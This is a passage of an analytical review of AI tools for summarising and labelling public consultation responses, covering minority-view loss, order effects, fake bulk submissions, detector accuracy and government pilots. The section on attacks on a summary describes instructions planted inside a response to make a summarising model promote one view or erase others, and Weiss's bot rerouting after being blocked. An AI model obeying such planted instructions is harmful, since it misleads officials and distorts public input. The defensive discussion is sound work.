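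Few large consultations have two people read every comment. Greenberg, Fernandez Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *A review of public comments*, analysed 9,957 comments on Medicare coverage of new Alzheimer's drugs. Four of them read 50 comments and drafted a list of themes. Three others double-coded 270 comments, less than 3% of the total, and refined the list. After more double-coding to train new team members, one person coded each remaining comment. The team chose not to count themes that seemed too nuanced, and mostly used words rather than numbers to describe how common a view was. A classification pipeline can look more exact than careful human work because it produces a number for every theme, including the nuanced ones.

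Greenberg and colleagues also show how much separating form letters from unique comments can change a summary. Medicare had proposed to cover the drugs only for patients in approved studies. Of all the comments that took a position, 82% opposed any coverage. Among the unique comments, 31% opposed any coverage, 37% backed the proposal and 31% wanted full coverage.

### Written summaries and minority views

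The largest test of how models summarize many responses in prose, which the labelling results don't cover, is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). For each of ten questions, on subjects from tariffs and tipping to how AI had changed people's lives, the researchers collected answers from 300 Americans. Five models then summarized batches of the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion, which the paper calls representativeness. They also rated how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

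Since nobody could collect human ratings for every pairing of an opinion with a summary, the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 of these sets of ratings. It predicts the four scores from a question, an opinion and a summary. They used it to score summaries by 18 models against each of the opinions summarized. The scores run from 0 to 1, with human ratings of 1 and 5 corresponding to 0.25 and 0.75. The best model averaged 0.62 overall and the worst 0.55, equivalent to ratings of about 4.0 and 3.4. Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from ten to about a hundred, then levelled off.

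To test minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on AI in people's lives, and had the models summarize each set. They defined a minority in two ways. First, they asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Second, they used software to find opinions whose embeddings lay far from their neighbours', meaning few people had written anything similar. The software compared each opinion with others that took the same stance on tariffs or covered the same AI topic.

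| Minority group | Tariffs: how much lower it scored | AI in people's lives: how much lower it scored |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their view was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions that software found unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

On the original five-point scale, a difference in representativeness of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point, and 0.02 is about a sixth. Randomly chosen groups of the same size as the software's minority differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is not a plausible explanation. When the researchers repeated the software test on all ten questions with 300 opinions each, the average difference was 0.036, or about 0.3 of a point.

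The two definitions picked out mostly different people. One person who wasn't sure what tariffs would do felt unusual but had written something common. Another made the rare argument that tariffs were good for public discussion of race, but didn't feel like a minority. The statistician's warning applies to the second example. However, a summary can leave out some responses without losing anything important. For example, the software also picked out someone who used AI for help with fermenting kombucha, which a minister doesn't need to know.

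The scoring model is the weakest part of the study. The correlation between its representativeness scores and people's ratings was 0.47 on the original questions and only 0.20 on two new ones. The model may simply give lower scores to opinions unlike those in its training data. The random groups can't rule this out, because most of the opinions in them are ordinary. This objection applies less to the result for people who only felt unusual, since many of them wrote ordinary opinions.

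An average also doesn't show whether every unusual opinion was slightly blurred or a few were lost completely. Losing a few completely would be much worse for a consultation.

The models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the gap on the ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from the weakest to the strongest, so more capable models won't necessarily close it. Different instructions might, because the researchers asked only for an overall summary and never told the models to keep rare views. In its review of earlier work, *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes one such method, which has a model list how often each opinion occurs before it writes the summary. This improved coverage of minority opinions in larger models but was less reliable in smaller ones.

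*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) gives the model a small selection of opinions in the same proportions as the full set. This should stop a large majority from crowding out a view that 10% of people hold. But an argument that only one person makes would probably be lost, because a proportional selection of 100 responses from 1,000 would include that person only one time in ten.

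### Order, political slant and balance

The order in which a model receives responses might also affect which ones get into the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of order when two models summarized 500 or 1,000 opinions, but *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles leaned towards whichever article came first.

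*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of an order effect. Five models summarized 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. A separate model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and software compared the result with the original speech. Three experts checked 30 of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate.

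Measuring speaker by speaker was necessary because the usual scores can be higher for a summary that misstates people's positions than for an accurate one. In a made-up debate about office spending on doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.72 on a standard similarity measure, while a fair paraphrase scored 0.62.

When all the speeches were in one prompt, most of the models underrepresented the middle of the debate. Two small models left out many of the middle speakers completely, while GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, the paper's regression implies a score of about 0.46 for the first speech and 0.17 for one halfway through. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this pattern.

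A stepwise method worked better. The model summarized each speech under fixed headings, such as position, argument and proposal. It then combined the summaries under each heading and wrote the final summary from the result. For Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the middle speech's score to about 0.26 but lowered the first speech's to 0.38, so part of the improvement came from representing early speakers less well.

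The different results on order may not conflict as much as they seem to. Among 1,000 short opinions on tariffs, somebody else has probably made the same point as the person in position 500, so the point can reach the summary even if the model neglects that text. The points in a parliamentary speech are less likely to be repeated elsewhere, so they may be lost if the model neglects the speech. If this is right, order matters little for common views but a great deal for rare ones like response 10, and an average over all the opinions would not show the effect on rare views. Officials can test this easily by shuffling the responses, running the summary several times and checking whether any arguments appear in some summaries but not others.

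Cunningham and colleagues also found a political slant. Summaries by the Claude models included more of what left-of-centre parties had said, and so did those by one small model once the stepwise method had reduced the order effect. The difference came mainly from omissions rather than false statements about what speakers had said. The regression controlled for when members spoke, but the parties may also have differed in how long or how concretely they spoke, which could explain some of the gap. The summaries also represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, even when the models worked from official English translations.

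A summary can mention every side and still give the wrong impression of the balance between them. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested this on two debates in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*. For each debate and its summary, they used a model to find the arguments for and against each provision, along with the arguments that support or attack those. They then used a formula to score each provision, with 0.5 for an even balance and higher numbers for net support. Only 19% to 53% of provisions, depending on the debate and the model, stayed on the same side of 0.5 in the summary as in the debate.

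Those percentages make the summaries look worse than they were, because several provisions scored almost exactly 0.5 in the original debate and a summary that moved one to 0.52 could count as a failure. Finding the arguments is also hard. Human experts agreed 76.6% of the time on how two statements were related, with kappas from 0.30 to 0.54, and the model used for this task matched their final labels 68% of the time.

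The larger shifts are more convincing. One provision, on continuing a programme to improve regulation, scored 0.47 in the debate and 0.89 in Claude Haiku 4.5's summary. That summary kept three supporting arguments but only one opposing argument, so an official who read nothing else would have thought that hardly anyone objected. Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary of the same debate kept six opposing arguments and scored 0.54.

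## Experiments with machine-written and manipulative submissions

People wrote the comments, opinions and speeches in those tests. In two American experiments, public officials received messages written by software, without knowing they were taking part in an experiment.

### A thousand machine-written comments on Medicaid

In 2019 Idaho asked for federal permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services invited comments. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Max Weiss used this consultation to test whether a program could submit machine-written comments in bulk and whether people could tell them apart from comments written by humans.

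Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 states, after swapping in Idaho place names. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. A program then filed them over four days, pausing at random. After 897 comments the site seems to have blocked the sending address, so the program sent the rest through Seattle and Frankfurt.

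CMS received 1,810 comments, and 55.3% of them were Weiss's. Many resembled the arguments that had persuaded courts to overturn work requirements in other states. Some included invented backgrounds, such as more than 35 years as a social worker. On the first working day after the deadline, Weiss told CMS which comments were machine-written and formally withdrew them, so the experiment can't show whether they would have affected CMS's decision.

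Weiss also had 108 people, recruited online, judge whether a person or a machine had written each of a random selection of the comments. They were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They recognized 31% of the machine-written comments and 67% of the others, so they took most of the comments to be human-written. Weiss had already thrown out the worse half of the model's output. The participants spent about 13 seconds on each comment, and officials who knew Medicaid and read more slowly might have done better.

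### Emails to 7,200 state legislators

In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe a 2020 experiment testing whether state legislators would answer machine-written emails as readily as human ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and GPT-3 wrote new letters based on these examples. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators, alternating between student-written and machine-written ones.

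Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023). If the emails are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, so the gap is probably real but small. There was almost no gap on gun control or health care. On education, the machine-written emails had a slightly higher reply rate, though that could be chance, and on the other three issues their reply rate was about four points lower. Some machine-written emails had obvious faults, such as one in which a constituent named Rebecca Johnson described herself as a single father.

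A reply is only a rough measure of whether an email was convincing, because an office may send a standard answer without considering the message closely. A reply also doesn't show that anyone changed a vote. Students rather than constituents wrote the human emails, so the experiment didn't compare machine-written emails with real emails from constituents.

### What current models change

Newer work updates parts of both experiments without deceiving officials. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, had people draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and comments written with it scored higher on quality, but the people who used it understood the policy no better. Polished writing is therefore a poor sign of how much a commenter knows, even when the commenter is real and honest.

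Models that choose their own arguments don't write quite what the public writes. When Spangher and colleagues asked models for feedback on proposed rules, only 18–30% of it matched points in real comments. The feedback was more general than the real comments, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Most models agreed most with government commenters and least with labor unions. Many such comments would probably push a summary towards generic criticism, but a campaign can instead tell the model what to argue.

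Officials have begun to notice surges in submissions that they attribute to AI. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 countries, including consultations on British local plans and on Japan's energy plan. In most cases, people acting in good faith had a model write the text and submitted it themselves. In the Japanese case, 46 people sent 3,940 comments, about a tenth of the total, according to *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025), which relays a Sankei News report. The ministry suspected that they had used AI.

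The 84 cases don't show how common this is, because Schmitz and colleagues included only surges that someone had already linked to AI. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* tested 144 comments from two regulatory proceedings with a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The detector classed 131 as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated. Most of the comments came from industry and advocacy groups, though, and neither proceeding had drawn a mass comment campaign.

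### Why rewording defeats duplicate checks

Investigators could find many of the fake net neutrality comments because they came from templates. Even versions made by swapping in synonyms from a list keep the same order and share many phrases, so software can still group many of them.

A language model can write each version from scratch. In the invented consultation on hiring audits, the small-firm owner wrote, "An audit would cost more than the software does." A model might rewrite this as "We would pay the auditor more than we pay for the program." The two sentences share no three-word sequence, so their Jaccard similarity is zero. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their duplicate check misses paraphrases and model rewrites, and they call detecting them an open problem.

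Comparing embeddings would put the two sentences close together, but it would also put the owner's comment close to the trade association's, which makes a similar point independently. Shared wording is much stronger evidence of a shared source than shared meaning is, because strangers often make the same popular argument but rarely write the same forty words. Once rewording takes no effort, officials can still find the theme but can no longer tell from the text how many people came up with it independently. Sending times and network addresses may help, although Weiss's program had already varied both.

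### What a detector can and cannot settle

Software is now much better at recognizing machine writing than Weiss's judges were. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models who had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, about the same as Pangram, a commercial detector. The same method with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, so checking a consultation the size of Canada's would cost about $300.

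A smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) had similar results. Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent models. With only 200 human texts, though, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 1.5%.

Consultation responses are harder for detectors to classify. Pangram works best on full sentences and more than 100 words (Chen et al., 2026, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*), and many comments are shorter. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), a cruder detector flagged 8.8% of Change.org petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The number of false alarms also depends on which verdicts the agency counts as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT,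 but about ten times as many when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted as AI.

Suppose 10,000 comments arrive and 500 are fake, written by a model and filed under the names of people who never agreed to it. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 475 of the 9,500 genuine comments. Even if it caught every fake, only 500 of its 975 flags, or 51%, would be right. With only 50 fakes, about one flag in eleven would be right.

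The results change a lot with the assumptions:

| Detector and comments | Fakes flagged | Genuine comments flagged | Share of flags that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all fakes, 5% false alarms | 500 | 475 | 51% |
| Catches 90%, 5% false alarms | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| Catches 97%, 0.01% false alarms | 485 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Same detector, but a fifth of genuine commenters have a model polish their text | 485 | 1,217 | 28% |
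| Same detector, but software has disguised the fakes | 20 | 1 | 95% |

The last two rows use results from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors on the abstracts of academic papers. Pangram flagged 64% of older human-written abstracts that a model had only polished, and 80% of recent ones. The table uses the lower figure. Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the AI-written versions after a commercial rewriting tool had processed them. Detectors may perform differently on public comments, but the same pattern would be bad for an agency, because they would flag honest people who use a chatbot openly more often than a campaign that pays to hide its use of AI.

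The assumption that a fifth of genuine commenters use a model is plausible. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release. People who write in a second language or have never read a regulation have good reason to ask a model for help.

A better detector wouldn't solve this, because detecting machine-written text doesn't establish whether a comment represents a real person's view. The broadband industry's 2017 campaign put real people's names on comments without using a language model, so even a perfect detector would have missed them. It would also flag a real complaint that a job seeker dictated and had a chatbot tidy up.

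Desai and colleagues also asked models who had supplied a text's ideas, rather than its prose. On a smaller sample, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited a person with the ideas in 99% of the texts where a model had only written or edited the words. This could protect the job seeker, but knowing who supplied the ideas still doesn't establish whether a comment is legitimate. People who sign a form letter haven't supplied its ideas, yet their comments count. A fraudster could also think up the arguments and have a model write them out under a thousand stolen names.

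US law gives agencies little use for a detector's result on a single comment. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only that a commenter be a "person", as Brookings points out in *Robotic rulemaking*, and a person can submit machine-drafted text. Detectors are more useful for estimating the share of AI writing in a whole docket. Pew Research Center compared two versions of the detector Pangram on 62,370 web pages and found that they agreed on 96%, but with a kappa of only 0.61. Pew warns against treating the result for one page as definitive. A sudden jump in the share of AI writing would be a good reason to investigate, but not to discard anyone's comment.

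### Three attacks on a summary

The simplest attack inflates a theme's count by adding comments that make the same point. If all of Weiss's 1,001 comments had opposed the Idaho plan, and the other 809 had been evenly split, measured opposition would have risen from 50% to 78%. Removing duplicates defeats this attack when the comments are copies.

It doesn't work against many differently worded comments that seem to come from different kinds of people, which make a view look widespread as well as frequent. Weiss's set included comments from a doctor, a social worker and several parents, all invented, so a summary might have reported that patients and professionals shared the same concern. Such comments can also crowd out rare arguments. If a model reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen responses, adding as many fakes as there are genuine responses halves the chance that the sample includes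 the statistician's warning, even if every fake is about something else.

An attacker can also place instructions to the model inside a response, hoping the model will follow them instead of summarizing them. One submission may be enough. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested this on models that write a consensus statement from several people's answers. The attacks tried to promote one view, erase others or change the subject. Many models were vulnerable, especially when opinion was finely balanced, which is when a slanted summary can do the most harm. Combining several layers of defence reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

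Those models combined a few answers into one statement, while a consultation may have thousands of responses. If a model labels each response separately, a successful instruction planted in one response should spoil only that label, but if the model reads hundreds of responses together and writes the summary in one step, the same instruction could affect the whole summary. Officials can limit the damage by having ordinary code do the counting and check quotes against the originals.

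### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | Against copies and varied fakes | Against instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to an email address or phone | Slows them and leaves a trail | Little effect |
| Digital identity with a limit per person | Stops most | May deter, since the sender is known |
| Contacting a sample of respondents | Can reveal them afterwards | Little effect |
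| Reporting arguments without counts | Removes much of the reward | No effect |
| Random selection of participants | Stops outsiders from adding responses | Leaves few people able to try |

Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, and Regulations.gov has one. But Schmitz and colleagues report that these tests no longer reliably distinguish people from programs, and they have always been hard for people with some disabilities. A code sent to a phone or email address is a stronger check. It would have stopped much of the false attribution in 2017 if the code went to contact details the real person controlled, though a well-funded attacker can still obtain thousands of addresses.

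Digital identity goes further by letting an agency limit how often each person comments. With a limit of one each, the 46 people in Japan could have sent only 46 comments instead of 3,940. The main drawbacks are reduced access and anonymity. Schmitz and colleagues note that extra steps most deter poorer people and those less used to digital services. An employee who wants to criticize the boss's hiring software may also say nothing if commenting requires an identity document.

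One planner quoted by Planning Magazine suggests checking people's identities first and then letting them comment anonymously. This helps, but someone still has to hold the identity data securely, and removing names offers less protection than it used to. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, given one comment and no other help, named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. People who have published little online are much harder to identify.

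Contacting a sample of the named commenters tests directly whether they sent their comments, which a detector can't do. If 5% of those who answer would deny sending one, 60 replies give a 95% chance of finding at least one denial. The Los Angeles air district got only five replies, so agencies would do better to ask people, when they submit, for permission to follow up. Invented people never reply, so staff should also record how many addresses don't work. The method requires contact details from everyone, and some people will not like a government office asking whether they sent a comment criticizing it.

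An agency that reports arguments without counting them can accept anonymous comments and doesn't need to collect personal data. The approach also fits US law, which doesn't require agencies to weigh volume. But Marcum and Paine, who used to handle public comments in government, think totals can serve as a "social barometer" of support or opposition. Without totals, people who have only their agreement to add lose most of their influence, and a minister can't tell a common complaint from a rare one. False evidence also remains a problem, since a single invented story about a medical emergency may persuade officials. Staff would still have to check the facts that matter to the decision.

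If officials choose at random whom to ask, an outsider can't change the result by sending more responses. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recommends a related method, regular surveys of known constituents such as people who have used a public service. Random selection still leaves gaps because some people refuse the invitation. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* proposes combining several assemblies to include people whom a single one misses. Organizers also need names and contact details, though they can keep them out of the published results.

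The largest drawback is that nobody can take part without an invitation. In a country with 30 million adults, a random survey of 1,000 would have a 1 in 30,000 chance of including the retired statistician.

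## Government tools in use and how they were evaluated

An open consultation lets people write in without an invitation, but officials then have to deal with every response. Britain has published detailed evaluations of two tools for handling these responses, Consult and the Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). The people who built each tool also evaluated it. They used consultations on subjects such as lip fillers and driving tests, so the results may not carry over to AI policy.

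### Consult's first live test

Consult drafts themes for officials to edit, then assigns the themes to responses. The Scottish Government was the first to try it on a live consultation, on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organizations, according to its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial for the Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult. Four Scottish officials reviewed the themes over several rounds. They saw a short list, the longer list behind it, and example responses for each theme (three at first, later ten). Six reviewers then went through the responses, each shown with Consult's themes already ticked, and changed the ticks they disagreed with.

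The main measure was an F1 score for each response, averaged over all of them. If P is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept, and R is the share of the reviewer's final themes that Consult had found, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose Consult had tagged response 6, from the trade association, only with "cost", and a reviewer had added "existing law". Precision would be 1, recall would be 0.5 and F1 would be 0.67. In the Scottish consultation, the average F1 was 0.76, and reviewers left the tags on 60% of responses unchanged.

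The science department (DSIT) announced "nearly identical results" in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025). That overstates the similarity. On the one question with full counts, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the review, B had 329 and A had 250. The evaluation treats this as a small difference because each theme moved only one place, but a minister who relied on Consult's ranking would have been wrong about the most common concern. On two other questions, a theme moved five places.

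Consult was also poor at identifying responses that didn't fit the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or marked a negative tone. But in about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given". A summary based on Consult's labels would have made those respondents seem to have no argument.

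When the reviewers rechecked these responses, they often found that the longer list had covered the missing points. Consult had therefore identified many of the arguments, but they were lost when the software condensed the list or officials edited it. The officials found the editing exhausting and concluded that they should have edited less. Makinson and colleagues accept that this editing would not scale.

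### A larger test with 125 reviewers

The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to know whether it could rely on Consult for a 2025 consultation on disability benefits. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed each of 1,000 answers per question, and the F1 score between their final labels was 0.710. In the second phase, one person reviewed each of the other 70,738 answers, and the F1 score between Consult's labels and the reviewer's was 0.816. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult's labelling was at least as good as a human process.

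The comparison can't support that conclusion, because both reviewers started from Consult's labels, and separate edits to the same labels tend to match the original better than they match each other. Suppose Consult tags response 10 with discrimination. One reviewer adds a theme about competition between suppliers, and the other adds one about people shut out of work. Each reviewer's labels then have an F1 score of 0.67 against Consult's but only 0.5 against the other reviewer's, even though both reviewers thought Consult had missed something.

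The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between them. For a separate batch of responses from a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers in the first phase, while the reviewers scored 0.48 with each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Better themes and reviewers who made fewer changes may each explain some of the increase, which is too large to credit to Consult's labelling alone.

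In the second phase of the main test, reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so they did not simply approve whatever they saw. They also marked 4.5% of the answers "None of the above", which the Incubator for AI takes as a sign that the list of themes had no major gaps. That is reasonable for common themes, but rare ones could still be missing, and those roughly 3,200 answers are the obvious place to look for them. The check on rankings could not help with rare themes either, because it excluded any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses.

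### The transport department's tool and its 90%

The Department for Transport built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and runs it on Google's Gemini models. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes the method. The model goes through the responses several times in different random orders and lists the themes each time. A further step merges the lists. The tool also looks for "golden insights", rare themes that could matter to policy. Officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list. Several model runs then label every response, and a theme counts only if most of them assign it. This vote improves average accuracy but discards labels that only a minority of runs assign.

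Google advertises "up to 90% accuracy (various measures used)" for CAT. The department's own results depend heavily on whether people had seen CAT's output before answering.

| What the department compared | Had people seen CAT's output? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of themes, 11 questions | No | CAT found 75% of people's themes |
| Lists of themes, 32 questions | Yes | CAT had found 90% of the final themes |
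| Labels on responses, 11 questions | No | F1 of 0.75 |
| Labels on responses, 7 questions | Yes | F1 of 0.93 |

The advertised figure probably comes from the second row. If so, it means that nine in ten themes on the officials' final lists were already in CAT's draft, not that CAT labelled 90% of responses correctly.

People who edit a draft tend to keep much of it, which pushes up the scores in the second and fourth rows. But the questions also differed, and the department upgraded the models during the live pilots. One call for ideas, on a national transport strategy, supplied questions for both theme tests. On those questions CAT found about 75% of the themes when people worked separately and 84% when they edited its draft, so the effect of seeing the draft may be smaller than the headline figures suggest. (Only three of the questions were in the first test, so this is a rough estimate.)

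Half of CAT's themes in the blind test matched nothing on the lists written by people. The unmatched themes could be real ones that people overlooked, points too minor to list, or made up by the tool. The department did not distinguish between these possibilities.

CAT agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.56 against 0.52, but nearly all of those people were crowd workers. Two of the department's own researchers separately labelled 50 responses to one question without seeing CAT's output, and they had a kappa of 0.77 with each other and 0.60 with CAT. That sample is small, but the comparison matters because CAT would replace trained researchers. CAT did better on two other questions, with kappas of 0.83 and 0.90, but only one researcher did the full labelling for each.

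The golden insights are the feature most likely to preserve response 10, and the evidence for them is weak. In the live pilots, 90% of the golden insights on the final lists came from CAT. For a consultation on driving-test bookings the figure was 100%, so officials added none. But each question there had about 25,600 responses. For a question with 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of responses, the department's calculator gives a sample of about 120 responses. That would be less than half a percent of the responses to one of those questions, and it would have a 30% chance of missing even a theme that appears in 1% of them. Officials who add no rare arguments after reading so few responses have not shown that CAT found them all.

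CAT calculates a confidence interval for how common each theme is by repeatedly resampling the labelled responses. The interval therefore accounts for chance differences in who is in the sample, but not for labelling errors. For a theme in 5% of 25,600 responses, it would extend about 0.3 percentage points either side of the estimate. In the blind test, nearly three in ten of CAT's labels were ones that people had not given, so the interval could be narrow even when the estimate is badly wrong.

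### Tests for demographic bias

A tool that is accurate on average could still make more errors on responses from some groups, such as people who write in a second language. The Department for Transport tested this with about 1,200 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They answered three questions and gave their age, disability status, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. The department used a regression to see whether these characteristics predicted the F1 score for a person's response.

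The only statistically significant differences were that scores for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents were less than three percentage points higher than those for white respondents. For the 129 people whose main language was not English, the estimate was one point lower, with a margin of error of about four points.

The test is good evidence against large gaps among people like those in the sample. But only 11 participants were 70 or over, only seven had no formal qualifications, and all were comfortable enough online to do paid studies. The test also covered only how CAT assigned themes that people had already written. If CAT tended to leave older people's concerns off the list of themes, this test would not detect it.

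The disability benefits consultation provided a better sample because the respondents were real and the form asked whether they had a health condition or disability. Consult scored 0.819 for those who said yes and 0.815 for those who said no. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.41% of the first group's answers and 4.39% of the second's, so the list of themes seems to have fit both groups' answers about equally well. But the reviewers had seen Consult's labels, and a yes-or-no question can't show whether Consult does worse with people who have a particular kind of disability, such as a learning disability.

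### Pilots in Greenwich, New Zealand and Australia

Greenwich's planners used PlanAI, which the University of Liverpool built with the planning service for Greater Cambridge and trained on 15 years of Cambridge consultation data, according to MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026). In Cambridge, it cut analysis time from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Greenwich was one of five authorities that tried it next, and had three months to process its 3,000 comments and revise its plan. Staff found that it filed some comments under the wrong planning policy, and that overlapping policies made sorting harder. Elsewhere in the pilot, some reports did not at first show how many responses raised each issue. MHCLG Digital reports efficiency gains of around 90% but gives no accuracy score.

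Victoria University of Wellington's *Trialling large language models to summarise responses to public consultations* describes a trial of three models with the New Zealand ministries responsible for business, education and primary industries. In a separate case, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation received 22,821 submissions on a proposed law about regulatory standards. A research company used a language model to classify each one as supporting, partly supporting, opposing or unclear. Ministry staff read 939 submissions for themes and looked at another 605 separately, according to RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025).

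This division of work is sensible because models are much better at identifying stances than themes. But the staff looked for themes in only 939 submissions, or 4% of the total. If those were a random sample, an argument that 20 people made had only slightly better than an even chance of appearing in it.

Australia's government used AI tools on a consultation about regulating AI in high-risk settings, the only case here that concerns AI policy. Staff read every response and checked the AI summaries against both the originals and an analysis made without AI, according to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026). They still had trouble with overly general outputs, faulty software and unpredictable costs.

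The cleanest comparison of written summaries is now old. In 2024, Australia's financial regulator had people grade summaries of public submissions without telling them that AI had written some. Johnson (2024) reported that the human summaries scored about twice as high as the AI ones. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* notes that Amazon Web Services, which wrote the report on the trial, cautioned that other models might do better. Current models very probably would, and other governments could repeat the blind grading with them.

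Spangher and colleagues count at least seven US federal agencies that report using AI on public comments, but this does not show how accurate the tools are or how many comments staff still read.

### What people check, and what they can miss

| Use | Task | Volume | Model | What people checked | Measure of success | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | Themes and labels | 2,207 respondents, six questions | Topic modelling and language models | Themes, then the labels beside each response | F1 of 0.76 | Builder |
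| Consult, disability benefits | Themes and labels | 87,738 answers checked | Topic modelling and language models | Themes, then the labels beside each of those answers | F1 of 0.816 | Builder |
| CAT | Themes, rare themes and labels | About 200,000 answers | Gemini | Themes, after reading a sample of responses; labels optional | 75% of themes found blind, 90% live | Builders |
| PlanAI, Greenwich | Summaries, sorting by policy | 3,000 comments | Liverpool's own model | Draft output | Time saved | Ministry that funded it |
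| New Zealand, regulatory standards | Stance | 22,821 submissions | Language model | Themes in 939 submissions | – | – |
| New Zealand, three ministries | Summaries and analysis | – | Three language models | – | – | University and ministries |
| Australia, AI regulation | Summaries and themes | – | AI tools | Every response and every output | Match with the originals and with analysis without AI | Government |

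An official who checks only a list of themes can spot overlapping or badly worded ones, but the list will look complete even if it omits the statistician's warning. CAT's users read a sample of responses for this reason, though the sample is much more likely to reveal a missing theme if that theme is common than if it is rare.

Checking labels with the response on the same screen, as the Scottish reviewers did, is a stronger safeguard. But they still worked from a list with a suggestion already ticked, and they spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. If Consult had ticked "fairness to applicants" for response 10, a reviewer in a hurry could easily have agreed, because the statistician does worry about applicants. The reviewer would have to think to notice that the argument is about the audits.

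Reading all the originals is the most reliable method, and it is practical for smaller consultations. In Nelson, New Zealand, council staff and elected members read all 1,505 submissions on a long-term plan, while a language model counted views for and against and produced a starting point for the report. *Half a million words analysed by AI* (2024), from Britain's Government Actuary's Department, describes a similar approach to almost 120 long responses. ChatGPT summarized about 50 of the largest, and staff read all the responses.

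Britain's DSIT said in May 2025 that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without manually reviewing every response. They would still check the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses, using a dashboard that they can filter and search. Searching for an argument helps only if someone already suspects it is there. Officials also can't rely on the model's probabilities to identify doubtful labels. When the Department for Transport looked at the probabilities behind CAT's labels, they were all close to 100%, even for labels that reviewers rejected.

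Officials could check the model with less bias, and little extra work, by labelling a random sample of responses before they see its output. The Department for Transport came close to this on a rail consultation, where officials found the themes by hand and used CAT's list only to cross-check their own.

### Savings and the cost of checking

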